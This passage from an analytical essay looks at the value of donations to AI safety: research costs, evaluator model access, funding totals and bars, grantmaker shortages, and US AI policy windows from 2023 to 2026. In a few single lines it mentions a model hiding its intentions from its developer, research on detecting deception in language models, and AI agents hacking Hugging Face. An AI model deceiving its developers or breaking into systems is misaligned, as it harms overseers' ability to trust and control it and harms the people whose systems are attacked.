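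Open-weight models allow much more, because anyone can download the weights, the numbers that training produced, and inspect or change them. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates that such models trail the best closed ones by a few months to a year. In their data, which end in November 2025, open models gave the best value at low and medium cost, while closed models had the lowest error rates. For research on how language models work in general, an open model a few months old may be good enough. But researchers can't use it to find out whether the newest closed model would hide its intentions from its developer.

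A few outsiders can now work inside AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. It gives other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Individuals can also enter through the Anthropic Residency, which cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) describes as a paid placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders.

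### Access that money can't buy

A donor can pay an evaluator's salary, but the AI company decides whether the evaluator gets access to its models. Resolution expects some of the most advanced models to stay out of general use for long periods after companies build them. Companies may refuse to share those models with groups that have weak security, and others may sometimes have a say in the decision. If these restrictions become more common, later donations will buy less of the model access evaluators most need, however cheap tokens become.

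Good security at least improves a group's chances of getting model access. METR (2026) describes two security incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others searched its systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it has since increased its spending on security.

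This favours large organisations. If adequate security costs $500,000 a year (an illustrative figure), that comes to $50,000 per person in a ten-person group and about $8,000 per person in a sixty-person one. Resolution lists being able to share security costs between research teams as one reason to be large.

Resolution's founders could have had access and security by joining an AI company. They stayed outside partly because they think it is easier to raise the alarm from there, which they may need to do if they find that alignment is very hard. They also believe safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches. A grant to Resolution therefore funds researchers with somewhat more independence and less access than they would have at an AI company.

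### A ten-person group in 2024 and 2026

The table shows what the same small research group would cost at two dates. Asterisks mark assumptions. Researcher pay is the rounded midpoint of METR's range at each date, and operations pay for 2026 is the midpoint of Redwood's range for its head of people operations.

| Yearly cost | May 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven researchers* | $1,820,000 | $2,730,000 |
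| Three operations staff* | $450,000 | $675,000 |
| Payroll taxes and benefits, 25% of pay* | $568,000 | $851,000 |
| 100,000 H100-hours, on demand* | $390,000 | $392,000 |
| Use of the newest AI models* | $50,000 | $780,000 |
| Office, travel and security* | $350,000 | $600,000 |
| Total | $3,628,000 | $6,028,000 |

The group costs 66% more in 2026, before adjusting for general inflation. Nearly 60% of the increase is pay and benefits, and about 30% is model use. The model figure is the least certain because it assumes that the bill for the newest models triples each year, the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range, and that this continued after their data end. If the group needs only 2024-level models, that bill falls almost to zero and the total is $5.25 million, up 45%. The 2024 budget would pay for a group of six or seven in 2026.

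The group's cost depends about as much on the employer as on the year. If researchers earn $170,000, the midpoint of the Center for AI Safety's range, and operations staff still earn $150,000, the 2026 group costs $3.8 million even when it uses the newest models. That is only slightly more than the METR-style group cost in 2024, though the two groups may not do equally good work.

### What the large grants pay for

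The biggest grants of 2026 are consistent with these costs. Redwood's grant of more than $70 million over two years is at least $35 million a year, enough to support about 58 people at the table's $603,000 each. Redwood pays higher salaries, so it could afford fewer. Resolution's budget is harder to judge because it hasn't said how long its $160 million should last. If the grant covers 200 person-years, such as fifty people for four years, that is $800,000 per person-year, or $540,000 counting only the guaranteed $108 million. Resolution plans to spend heavily on tokens for AI systems that help with the research.

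Epoch AI gives a better idea of whether costs are rising faster than output, because its *Funders* page lists past grants by date. Coefficient Giving has renewed its support with $68 million over three years, and the first payment listed is $22.7 million, almost exactly a third of the total. In the preceding eighteen months, Coefficient gave Epoch about $11.8 million, or roughly $7.9 million a year, including $600,000 earmarked for computing. Its yearly support is therefore rising to about 2.9 times the earlier rate, while Coefficient says Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity.

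On those figures, each unit of capacity costs Coefficient about the same as before. This is a better result than in the worked budget, but Epoch also earns money from contracts, and the tripling is only planned. The comparison also covers a shorter period, and Epoch's costs may not follow METR's because Epoch collects data and runs benchmarks.

Large grants are poor evidence that safety research now gives less value for money. Coefficient encouraged these organisations to propose bigger plans, and says it wants them to have more computing power and salaries that can compete for top people. A grant may be ten times as large because the group plans to do ten times as much. But when one funder backs higher pay at several organisations, it may also raise the salaries other employers have to offer.

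### What AI tools add to each researcher's output

AI tools may already offset some of these costs. Resolution reports that coding agents, which write and run programs largely on their own, have improved rapidly since late 2025. It describes automated experiments as feasible now, and cites frontier models' recent results in mathematics as a sign that the models can help with theory.

How much this speeds up safety research is much less clear. Resolution says the models lack the judgement that experienced researchers use to decide which theorem to prove or which experiment to run, and that mistakes in work that depends on this judgement can be very hard to catch. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, a group of theorists say they joined partly to use AI in their research but don't know how much it will help. These views come without measurements, from people who have committed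 their careers to the tools.

The worked budget does show how large the gain has to be. Since the group costs 66% more, each dollar buys as much research as in 2024 only if each person gets 66% more done. Suppose a share s of their work is coding and running experiments, AI makes that part k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as ever. Output per person is then multiplied by

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

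With s at 50%, the tools have to make coding about five times as fast to break even, or 2.6 times as fast if the group needs only 2024-level models. With s at 30%, even instant coding raises output by only 43%, so the tools can't make up for the higher costs in either case.

Whether a grant buys more than it did in 2024 therefore depends partly on how much of the team's work the tools speed up. If coding becomes five times as fast, a team that spends 70% of its time on coding produces about 2.3 times as much, or 37% more per dollar than in 2024. A team of theorists that spends 30% of its time on coding produces 32% more, or about 21% less per dollar. The theorists could reduce this shortfall by renting fewer chips, and they would produce more per dollar than in 2024 if AI sped up their proofs as well.

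Even where research per dollar rises, V may not rise, because other funders' grantees have the same tools. But some work has become more useful for reasons unrelated to its price. METR's tests cost more now partly because the models it studies can do more, and finding out whether those models are dangerous may be far more useful than the same tests were in 2024.

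## Funding records and what grantmakers report

Prices determine how much work a dollar buys, but V also depends on how much other donors give. In 2017, the AI safety field spent about $9 million. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than it committed in all of 2025.

### What each total counts

The available totals come from separate sources and don't form a single series. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, collects earlier estimates and adds up the major funds' grant databases. Coefficient Giving reports its own commitments from 2024 onwards. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) allows a much broader estimate, because it puts climate philanthropy in 2023 at $9–15 billion, about 20 times what donors gave to AI safety and security in 2024. This implies that donors gave $450–750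 million to AI safety and security that year.

| Year | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | The whole field, in an estimate by the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2019 | $40 million | Effective altruist donors, in an estimate by 80,000 Hours |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | All work on AI risk, in an estimate by Ord |
| 2023 | $80 million | Open Philanthropy ($46 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($30 million) and the Long-Term Future Fund ($4 million) |
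| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving's technical safety, security and fieldbuilding grants |
| 2024 | $450–750 million | All philanthropy for AI safety and security |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving, same categories as in 2024 |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving, same categories, expected for the full year |

The Centre for Effective Altruism's 2017 estimate comes from a report on how the field's funding changed between 2014 and 2017. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. That single gift was more than the whole field spent in 2017, presumably because recipients spread large gifts over several years.

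Part of the apparent growth across these figures comes from a change of definition. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $46 million in technical safety grants alone for 2024. That happens to equal the *Overview* figure for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2023, so it isn't clear that the funder gave much more in 2024 than in 2023. The broad 2024 total is also hard to reconcile with the $168 million. Todd wrote late that year that more than half of AI safety philanthropy came from Good Ventures, which would have to mean at least $225 million. The most likely explanation is that the broad total includes policy work.

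The table omits some very large sums. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021, about twice what Open Philanthropy had ever given to AI safety. In 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce, more than the three funds in the table gave that year. Such money affects V even when it isn't philanthropic, because it can pay for some of the same work.

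### A sixfold rise in two years

Coefficient's figures for 2024 to 2026 are comparable with one another and show a sixfold rise in spending. Under logarithmic returns, where the value of the next dollar, V, is inversely proportional to spending, the next dollar in 2026 does a sixth as much good as in 2024. Under square-root returns, it does about 41% as much.

The result is similar if V depends on all the money the field has ever received. According to the *Overview*, Open Philanthropy had given AI safety about $336 million in total. Adding $351 million and then $1 billion multiplies that by five, so V falls to a fifth of its earlier value. The real fall is probably smaller, because the $336 million is based on a narrower definition than the later figures.

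Both calculations assume that the field's opportunities stayed the same. If there are now N times as many opportunities at every level of quality, V is N times the calculated value. This means V has not changed if opportunities also grew sixfold, and has halved if they tripled.

Funding opportunities have multiplied. Early in 2025, Coefficient Giving saw that more capable AI models were making experimental safety research easier. A lack of useful research directions had been holding the field back, but the main limits were now money and talent. Coefficient's technical safety team invited proposals on specific topics and made over 200 grants that year, totalling $157 million, more than three times the amount it gave in 2024. The supply of talent has grown too. MATS, a training programme, had 5 fellows in its first cohort and now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year. But these examples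 aren't enough to estimate N, and Coefficient judges the quality of its own funding opportunities.

Spending has also risen less than commitments. The grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI total about $298 million, but Redwood's covers two years and Epoch's covers three. If Resolution's lasts four years, the three grants pay for about $98 million of work a year. Some of the 2024 grants also covered several years, but most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for AI safety and other catastrophic risks date from this year, so the money reaching researchers has probably grown less than sixfold.

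Coefficient's two main reasons for hurrying are that transformative AI may arrive sooner than it expected and that it wants the field to be ready for new donors. Both would be reasons to spend more even if V were falling, so its spending doesn't prove that opportunities are getting better. Berger also writes that many of the best grants were "deeply inframarginal", meaning far above the funding bar, so their quality is little evidence of how much good the last dollar does.

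Even Coefficient didn't foresee the increase in its AI giving. In March 2026 Berger warned that this giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might concentrate on starting organisations that could grow later, but by September it was on course to nearly triple.

### The funding bar since 2021

The funding bar is a more direct guide to V, and it has moved in both directions. In 2021, *Is effective altruism growing?* described a funding "overhang" and recalled a 2015 prediction that money would grow faster than the number of people able to use it. Its author had begun to doubt this prediction a couple of years before the 2021 piece, but then investments soared. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and gave AI safety projects roughly $32 million by August. MacAskill (2022) wrote in *EA and the current funding situation* that effective altruism's finances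 had changed greatly.

Todd (2022) observed in *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'* that the overhang seemed to have gone by July 2022. He suggested talking about the funding bar going up or down instead, because "overhang" implies that the field has more than some correct amount of money.

FTX went bankrupt that November, and Open Philanthropy paused most new grants aimed at the long-term future, including those for AI safety. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023), who co-founded the funder, explains how it set a new bar for grants. Staff ranked nearly all its grants from the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX's funders. They ranked parts of some grants separately, since a project's first million dollars can do much more than its second. Then they worked out how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to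 50 years, and set the bar to fit that budget.

About 40% of the money granted in those 18 months would clearly have passed the raised bar, and another 30% would have passed under some conditions, such as needing little staff time to investigate. Karnofsky's point estimate was 55%. If returns are logarithmic, keeping only the best 55% of spending makes the last dollar 1.8 times as valuable. So a donor who waited from early 2022 might have done nearly twice as much good per dollar a year later, as long as their savings were not in cryptocurrency or Meta shares. Karnofsky's reasons for raising the bar included the fall in Meta's share price and the growing number of people doing this kind of work.

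The 1.8 figure is no more reliable than the ranking, which mixed rough estimates with grantmakers' intuitions. Karnofsky had also seen attempts to estimate the good done per dollar directly, but didn't trust them enough to act on them. The bar therefore partly reflects how fast Open Philanthropy wanted to spend.

By late 2024, some groups faced a higher bar for funding than others. Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on digital sentience, and AI safety outreach in high schools. Todd, who had just advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its grants, guessed that many of the affected groups had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that the bar they faced in that round was 1.5 to 3 times higher. He expected donors to fill the most pressing gaps within a couple of years,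 so giving at the time looked especially valuable. But he thought large-scale alignment projects might later offer even better opportunities.

### Grants near the bar

The Long-Term Future Fund's median AI safety grant is about $25,000, compared with Open Philanthropy's $257,000. In 2023, when the fund was short of money, *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* listed fictional but representative projects that the fund might support at different levels of fundraising. Later examples of projects near the fund's threshold for funding include $60,000 for six months of independent research on detecting deception in language models, $175,000 for three years of a PhD on predicting how AI systems behave, and $6,000 for someone with a full-time job to do interpretability research at weekends.

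Most of these are sensible projects by people early in their careers. The fund was raising money, so it had an incentive to make them sound good, and it didn't reveal which of the later examples it had accepted. The lists still help a donor compare the value of such work with their other options.

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave out over $19 million, against a target of $5–15 million. It also listed the organisations that would have received more if it had allocated another $5 million or $10 million. Todd warned that the recommenders had put less effort into this part of the list. His own suggestions included SecureBio, which works on biological risks and had received $250,000, though he would have been happy for it to get $1 million. He also suggested funding more places at MATS, though he expected diminishing returns.

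*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round gave $34 million to 89 organisations. About $29 million of that (86%) went to AI, almost the same amount as in 2023, while Coefficient's giving has grown.

### The claim of 2 to 5 times

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote that it could typically point outside donors to AI safety grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones. Some of these were good projects that Good Ventures had chosen not to support. Others were policy groups that needed donors who suited their politics or their country. Coefficient also wrote that a single dominant funder has blind spots, and admitted that it had been slow to expand technical safety funding as AI improved.

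It also described an implicit match. Some grantees want no more than half their money from Good Ventures, so each outside dollar lets them accept another dollar from it. How much this is worth depends on what the second dollar would have done otherwise. Suppose a dollar does 1 unit of good at Good Ventures' margin and g units at the grantee. The outside dollar does g units, and it also moves a Good Ventures dollar from a use worth 1 to a use worth g. The total is

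g + (g − 1) = 2g − 1

If g is 1, the match adds nothing. To reach 2 to 5 this way, the grantee has to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as Good Ventures' margin before counting the match. That is plausible for an excellent group that limits its dependence on one funder, but probably not for most grantees.

Coefficient gave no calculation for the range, and its post invites people who give at least $250,000 a year to use its advice. But the claim isn't flattering to Coefficient's largest funder. Todd's estimate a year earlier supported the same conclusion, although he was also encouraging people to give.

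The range also compares two donors at the same moment, so it can't show whether opportunities are improving. Good Ventures' marginal grants have probably become less effective since then, as Coefficient's spending nearly tripled. That would raise the multiple even if the outside grants were no better than before.

### Too few grantmakers

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He calls this a low-confidence estimate that took 20 minutes. At $1 billion a year, that is $17–33 million per person. In his two and a half years at Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that looked good enough to fund get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them.

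*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, by Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser, says a new hire would probably move over $30 million in their first year, and that without the hire the money usually waits another year. If savings earn 5% and V falls by 20% over that year, each delayed dollar does 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 times as much good, so delaying $30 million by a year costs the equivalent of about $5 million. If V isn't falling, the delay costs nothing. The case for hiring grantmakers urgently therefore depends on opportunities getting worse, or on the delayed money never being granted.

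Both posts are recruitment appeals, and Hazell was about to join another funder, the Astralis Foundation. Readers of Muehlhauser's post were sceptical. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, said he could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He asked why Coefficient couldn't find such grants if part-time evaluators could do so in a month or two.

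Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four general reasons for such gaps. Some organisations want money from other funders. Some could use more money well, but not well enough to clear Coefficient's bar. Some have only recently become able to expand, and others are waiting for grantmaking staff to look at them. The last two reasons reflect a shortage of grantmakers, while the first reflects a shortage of donors and the second reflects diminishing returns.

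Four of Alexander's five groups were also among Todd's suggestions in 2024, and Coefficient has since funded almost all five, according to another commenter. Well-known organisations seem to have kept finding uses for larger sums, which is some evidence that the capacity to use funding has grown along with the amount available.

Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, questioned whether there was a shortage. Extrapolating from earlier counts, he estimated that the field had about 1,400 people, or 28 for each of 50 grantmakers, and said many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the relevant number was how many more people could work on safety with funding. Abramovitch wasn't persuaded, and thought plentiful money and few projects might be a reason for grantmakers to do the work themselves.

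The dispute depends on whether grantmakers can produce good projects by finding founders and helping them start organisations, which now takes up much of their time. If they can, more grantmakers means more good projects, but Aaron Scher commented that he had seen no evidence that would justify confidence in this. Coefficient reports strong success, and Berger cites MATS, which began as a side project with a $250,000 grant, though a funder would naturally mention successes like these.

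More than 1,500 people applied in Coefficient's spring hiring round, but Muehlhauser says that rounds often end with too few candidates above its bar, and that managers' time is scarce too. Some commenters suspected that the bar was too high. But Coefficient also closed its open call for AI governance proposals, partly to free staff for starting new projects. Because it gave up opportunities to free that time, the closure is stronger evidence of a staff shortage than anything in a job advertisement.

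### Small donors when judgement is scarce

If a fund already has more money than its staff can allocate, another $10,000 adds little. A small donor can do more by also choosing where the money goes. A grantmaker who allocates $30 million in 2,000 working hours averages $15,000 an hour, which leaves 40 minutes for a $10,000 grant. A donor who already knows the applicant, or can spend a weekend learning about them, may assess the grant better.

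Suppose a large fund's marginal dollar does 1 unit of good, while a dollar given to a neglected good project does 1.5 and a dollar given to a poor one does 0.3. A donor who chooses projects independently does more good than by giving to the fund if they pick a good project more than 58% of the time. If the fund would hold the money for a year, after which it would do only 0.84 units of good, the threshold falls to 45%. Someone with no special knowledge will struggle to reach either threshold, because most projects that professionals turn down are not good ones.

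Such a donor can instead rely on Coefficient's judgement by giving to a group it has already funded but that needs money from elsewhere. Muehlhauser says money from other sources is scarcer for these groups than money from Coefficient. Todd suggests that people with better information act as "angel donors" who find new organisations and pass them on to larger funders.

Small grants might also ease the shortage. In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, Peter Slattery proposed letting people start with tiny grants or part-time work and giving larger budgets to the most promising. A good record with $5,000 grants could help someone qualify to assess $5 million grants, although the two jobs require somewhat different skills.

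### Whether later money will saturate the field

People who expect V to fall point mainly to Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that this makes its seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares worth $112 billion. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth another $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half of the staff take part in donation matching, but that the fund won't pay for lobbying and much of Anthropic's safety research will stay inside the company. Anthropic announced the fund a month before selling shares to the public, when a reputation for generosity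 was useful. The head of Daffy, which runs donor-advised funds and works with Anthropic, expects its staff to give quickly. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches funders with projects, stresses that spending such money well is hard. Charities preparing to expand have reason to be hopeful. Berger, whose organisation stands to advise some of these donors, told Smith that he has "basically no idea" how much will come. None of them estimates what share will go to AI safety.

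The saturation argument is that money can arrive in a single year, while people and organisations take longer. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* estimates the coming wave of funding at around $50 billion a year across all causes and concludes that "we're not ready for it." Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, estimates what this would mean for AI safety. In his base case, yearly funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays roughly flat. In that scenario, the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion in 2028, so about $20 billion accumulates unspent before its capacity catches up in 2033.

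V can be estimated from the model's figures, although the model doesn't calculate it. By 2028, funding is 31 times its 2025 level and capacity is 4.2 times its 2025 level. If capacity measures the number of openings, returns are logarithmic and donors spend everything they have, V falls to about a seventh of its 2025 level by 2028, recovers by 2033, and is more than twice its 2025 level by 2035. Any money saved in the meantime would slow the recovery, because spare capacity in 2035 is only $8 billion a year. Saturation is therefore a strong reason to give early for donors who expect very capable AI around 2030, but a weak one for donors who expect it in 2040 and are willing to wait.

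Chuzeville calls this a scenario rather than a forecast, and its starting point looks too low. It puts all strict AI safety funding at $0.22 billion in 2025, well below Coefficient's $351 million that year, though part of the gap may come from different definitions. Coefficient's commitments for 2026 alone exceed the model's estimate of what the whole field can use in 2028. Either capacity has grown faster than in the model, or some of this year's money is already going to work that isn't ready for it. The jump in funding also comes from two sources, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, and depends on when they can sell shares.

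Large new donors have been slow to appear. Manifund found that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the biggest AI safety funders in 2026 had all been in the field for a long time. In Asterisk, Berger expects historically large increases in AI safety giving, but thinks well under half of the new philanthropic money will follow the lead of existing organisations like his. If the rest goes to other causes, or to safety projects that today's funders wouldn't have chosen, it will lower V less than one would expect from the totals.

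Predictions of abundant funding have also been wrong before. The surplus of 2021 became a shortage in under two years, largely because one donor's fortune vanished and another's shrank. The expected money now depends heavily on the value of two AI companies, and the organisations relying on it are much bigger. If those companies' shares crashed, grantmakers would probably raise their bar sharply, as they did in 2023, and a donor with money in other investments could fund good projects that had just lost their support.

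## Case histories of policy windows since ChatGPT

The value of advocacy money depends heavily on policy windows. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of them in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how health and transport issues reached the top of the US government's agenda.

### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon described three processes that run mostly separately. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, often after an accident or a striking statistic. Specialists work out proposals and argue about them, sometimes for decades. Elections, the public mood and organised interests change what politicians are willing to do. A policy window opens when officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and politicians have a reason to act, all at the same time.

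Some policy windows open on schedule, such as when a new Congress sits, and others open after a disaster. They close when officials think they have dealt with the problem, attention moves on, or different people take office. Windows rarely stay open long enough to develop a proposal from scratch, so advocates need one ready beforehand. They also need to get specialists and legislators used to an idea before it can pass, which Kingdon called "softening up".

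Suppose a policy window has a 25% chance of opening each year. A donor can fund a policy team at $1 million a year for five years, or hold the $5 million until a window opens. If the team needs a year to become useful, there is a 68% chance that a window opens while it is ready, compared with a 76% chance that one opens at any time in the five years. Ignoring interest, waiting is therefore better only if money spent after a window opens achieves more than 90% as much as the prepared team would.

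### 2023

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within months politicians who had paid little attention to AI were holding hearings on it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In June the British government announced a summit on AI safety.

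That October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. At the Bletchley Park summit two days later, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that acknowledged AI's potential for catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute.

Several of the groups that mattered had money before the window opened. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Its first director, Jason Matheny, later worked at the White House and in 2022 took over the RAND Corporation, a much older research institute. The Horizon Institute, which places technology fellows in Congress and federal agencies, also started in 2022. The Center for AI Safety received about $5 million from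 Open Philanthropy in the month ChatGPT appeared. Its statement must have cost very little beyond the staff time needed to collect signatures, but an unknown group would have struggled to collect them in May 2023.

RAND is a partial exception. Politico reported that RAND played a key role in Biden's order and that Open Philanthropy had given it more than $15 million that year, when the policy window was already open. Late funding could apparently still be useful if it went to an institution that officials already trusted, although nobody knows what the order would have contained without RAND.

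Organised opposition was weak at first. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, notes that AI companies spent 2023 insisting they were "pro-regulation", and calls such promises fickle. New donors were also slow to appear. In the discussion among AI company shareholders, one participant said they had expected far more donor interest after the statement than came, and another thought the collapse of FTX had hidden some of the growth. Open Philanthropy was raising its funding bar at the same time. An extra dollar for policy work was probably worth a lot in 2023, because politicians were listening, few opponents were spending, and other donors had pulled back.

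Much of what advocates won that year didn't last. After the 2024 election, the AI policy newsletter Transformer reported that the Senate Democratic leader's framework for AI legislation was "dead" and that Donald Trump would probably repeal Biden's order. Trump repealed it on his first day in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The two institutes survived under new names without the word "safety". A donor who paid for expertise inside government got more lasting value than one who paid only to influence the order.

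### California's two bills

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm co-sponsored the bill with Encode, a youth group founded in 2020, and Economic Security California Action. In California, co-sponsors are outside groups that help write a bill and campaign for it.

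California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, over objections from OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposal were in place, but Newsom had no strong reason to sign the bill.

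Newsom then asked a group of academics for recommendations, and Wiener drew on their work for a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and bars them from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic risks. It leaves out the vetoed bill's audits, shutdown requirement and liability rules. Encode and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored this bill too, along with a newer group, the Secure AI Project.

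A donor who judged the 2024 campaign on the day of the veto would have valued it at about zero. A year later the same groups had passed part of what they wanted, using relationships and arguments they had developed during the failed campaign. It isn't clear how much credit they deserve for the 2025 law, because the academics gave Newsom a version he could sign without appearing to reverse himself.

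The opponents were organising too. In mid-2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state regulation of AI. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts that Shakeel Hashim, the publication's editor, had just written that AI safety advocates kept losing "every single major policy fight". Then Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a compromise and the moratorium collapsed. The Senate voted it down 99 to 1. Child safety campaigners and state officials had also fought it, so AI safety donors can claim only part of the credit.

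SB 53 also gave the industry a new argument for overriding state AI laws. According to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, a software trade association responded that Congress should pass a "unified, national framework". That December, Trump signed an order telling government lawyers to challenge state AI laws. New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, but Transformer reported that the governor was trying to make it match SB 53. California's law still stands, though a federal statute could replace it with a weaker or stronger one.

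### 2026

Two political networks formed between the collapse of the moratorium and the start of 2026. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its biggest donors are the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, along with OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife. It advocates light regulation under a single federal law. Public First formed a few months later to oppose it, with backing from Anthropic and some of its employees. Each network runs super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

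Their largest fight was a June Democratic primary in New York. Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite this advantage of almost two to one, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

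Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates from federal filings that the networks put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million into this contest. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to closely contested general election races. Campaign finance researchers told Sledge that the industry had seen how unpopular AI was becoming.

The problem was easier to see by then. AI agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and people across the country were angry about data centres. In November, voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. Chow thinks anger over data centres helped the Democrats (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026).

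It is much harder to tell what the money did, because a donor could have predicted nearly all of the results below from party alone. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Of the candidates Public First backed, *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists four Democrats who won and four Republicans who lost, with one Republican senator as an exception. Leading the Future backed the Republican in all three competitive general election races it entered and lost each one. Groups that Gage calls AI populists, which want to make the industry's money a political liability, targeted eleven candidates, most of them Republicans, and all eleven lost.

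Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House with Public First's support. His district is safe for Democrats, so Public First's money probably made less difference than his years of work in the state senate. But in the next policy window, Congress will have a member who has already taken two AI safety bills through a legislature.

### The Congress of 2027

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a strong law on advanced AI in the first few months of 2027. He thinks it could go further than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, by requiring the government to test and approve the most powerful models, and that it might also leave states more room to regulate. The morning after the election, he estimated that Democrats could have as many as 56 Senate seats, at least four short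 of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster.

They also need Trump's signature. Hashim suggests the defeat may make Trump distrust the advisers who steered him towards the industry, but admits that nothing about Trump is certain. If Trump refuses, supporters need two-thirds of both houses, including at least eleven Republican senators on the same count.

Democrats may also disagree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that many different types of Democrat won, with little consensus among them. They expect pressure to pass policies that voters notice in their daily lives. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver.

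That pressure may help other proposals more than it helps safety advocates. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, and Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A halt to data centre construction may satisfy voters worried about electricity bills or jobs, but it would not require anyone to test the models running in existing data centres. Kingdon's account suggests that Congress will choose mostly from proposals its members already know, so advocates of testing requirements have perhaps a few months to explain them to new members and their staff.

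A donor who funds a new policy group in December 2026 will probably be too late to influence the bill. The donor can instead pay for more lawyers and lobbyists at a group that congressional offices already know, as Open Philanthropy did with RAND in 2023. If the bill stalls, the new group may be ready for the second year of this Congress or for whatever follows the 2028 election. A statute would be harder to undo than Biden's order, because repealing it would take another act of Congress.

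### Political spending on both sides

The essay that started the discussion among AI company shareholders estimated in 2025 that safety advocates were spending about $10 million a year to influence US policy, up from almost nothing a couple of years earlier. Opponents of regulation had just announced more than $100 million. The companies also had an advantage in ordinary lobbying. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $9.6 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025 alone, according to Transformer, although Meta lobbies on many other subjects and Anthropic has supported some safety rules.

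The gap has since narrowed a great deal.

| Period | Industry side | Safety side | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Over $100 million | About $10 million | Announced political funds; estimated yearly spending on US policy |
| April to July 2026 | Over $140 million | Over $100 million | Money each network's groups say they have raised |
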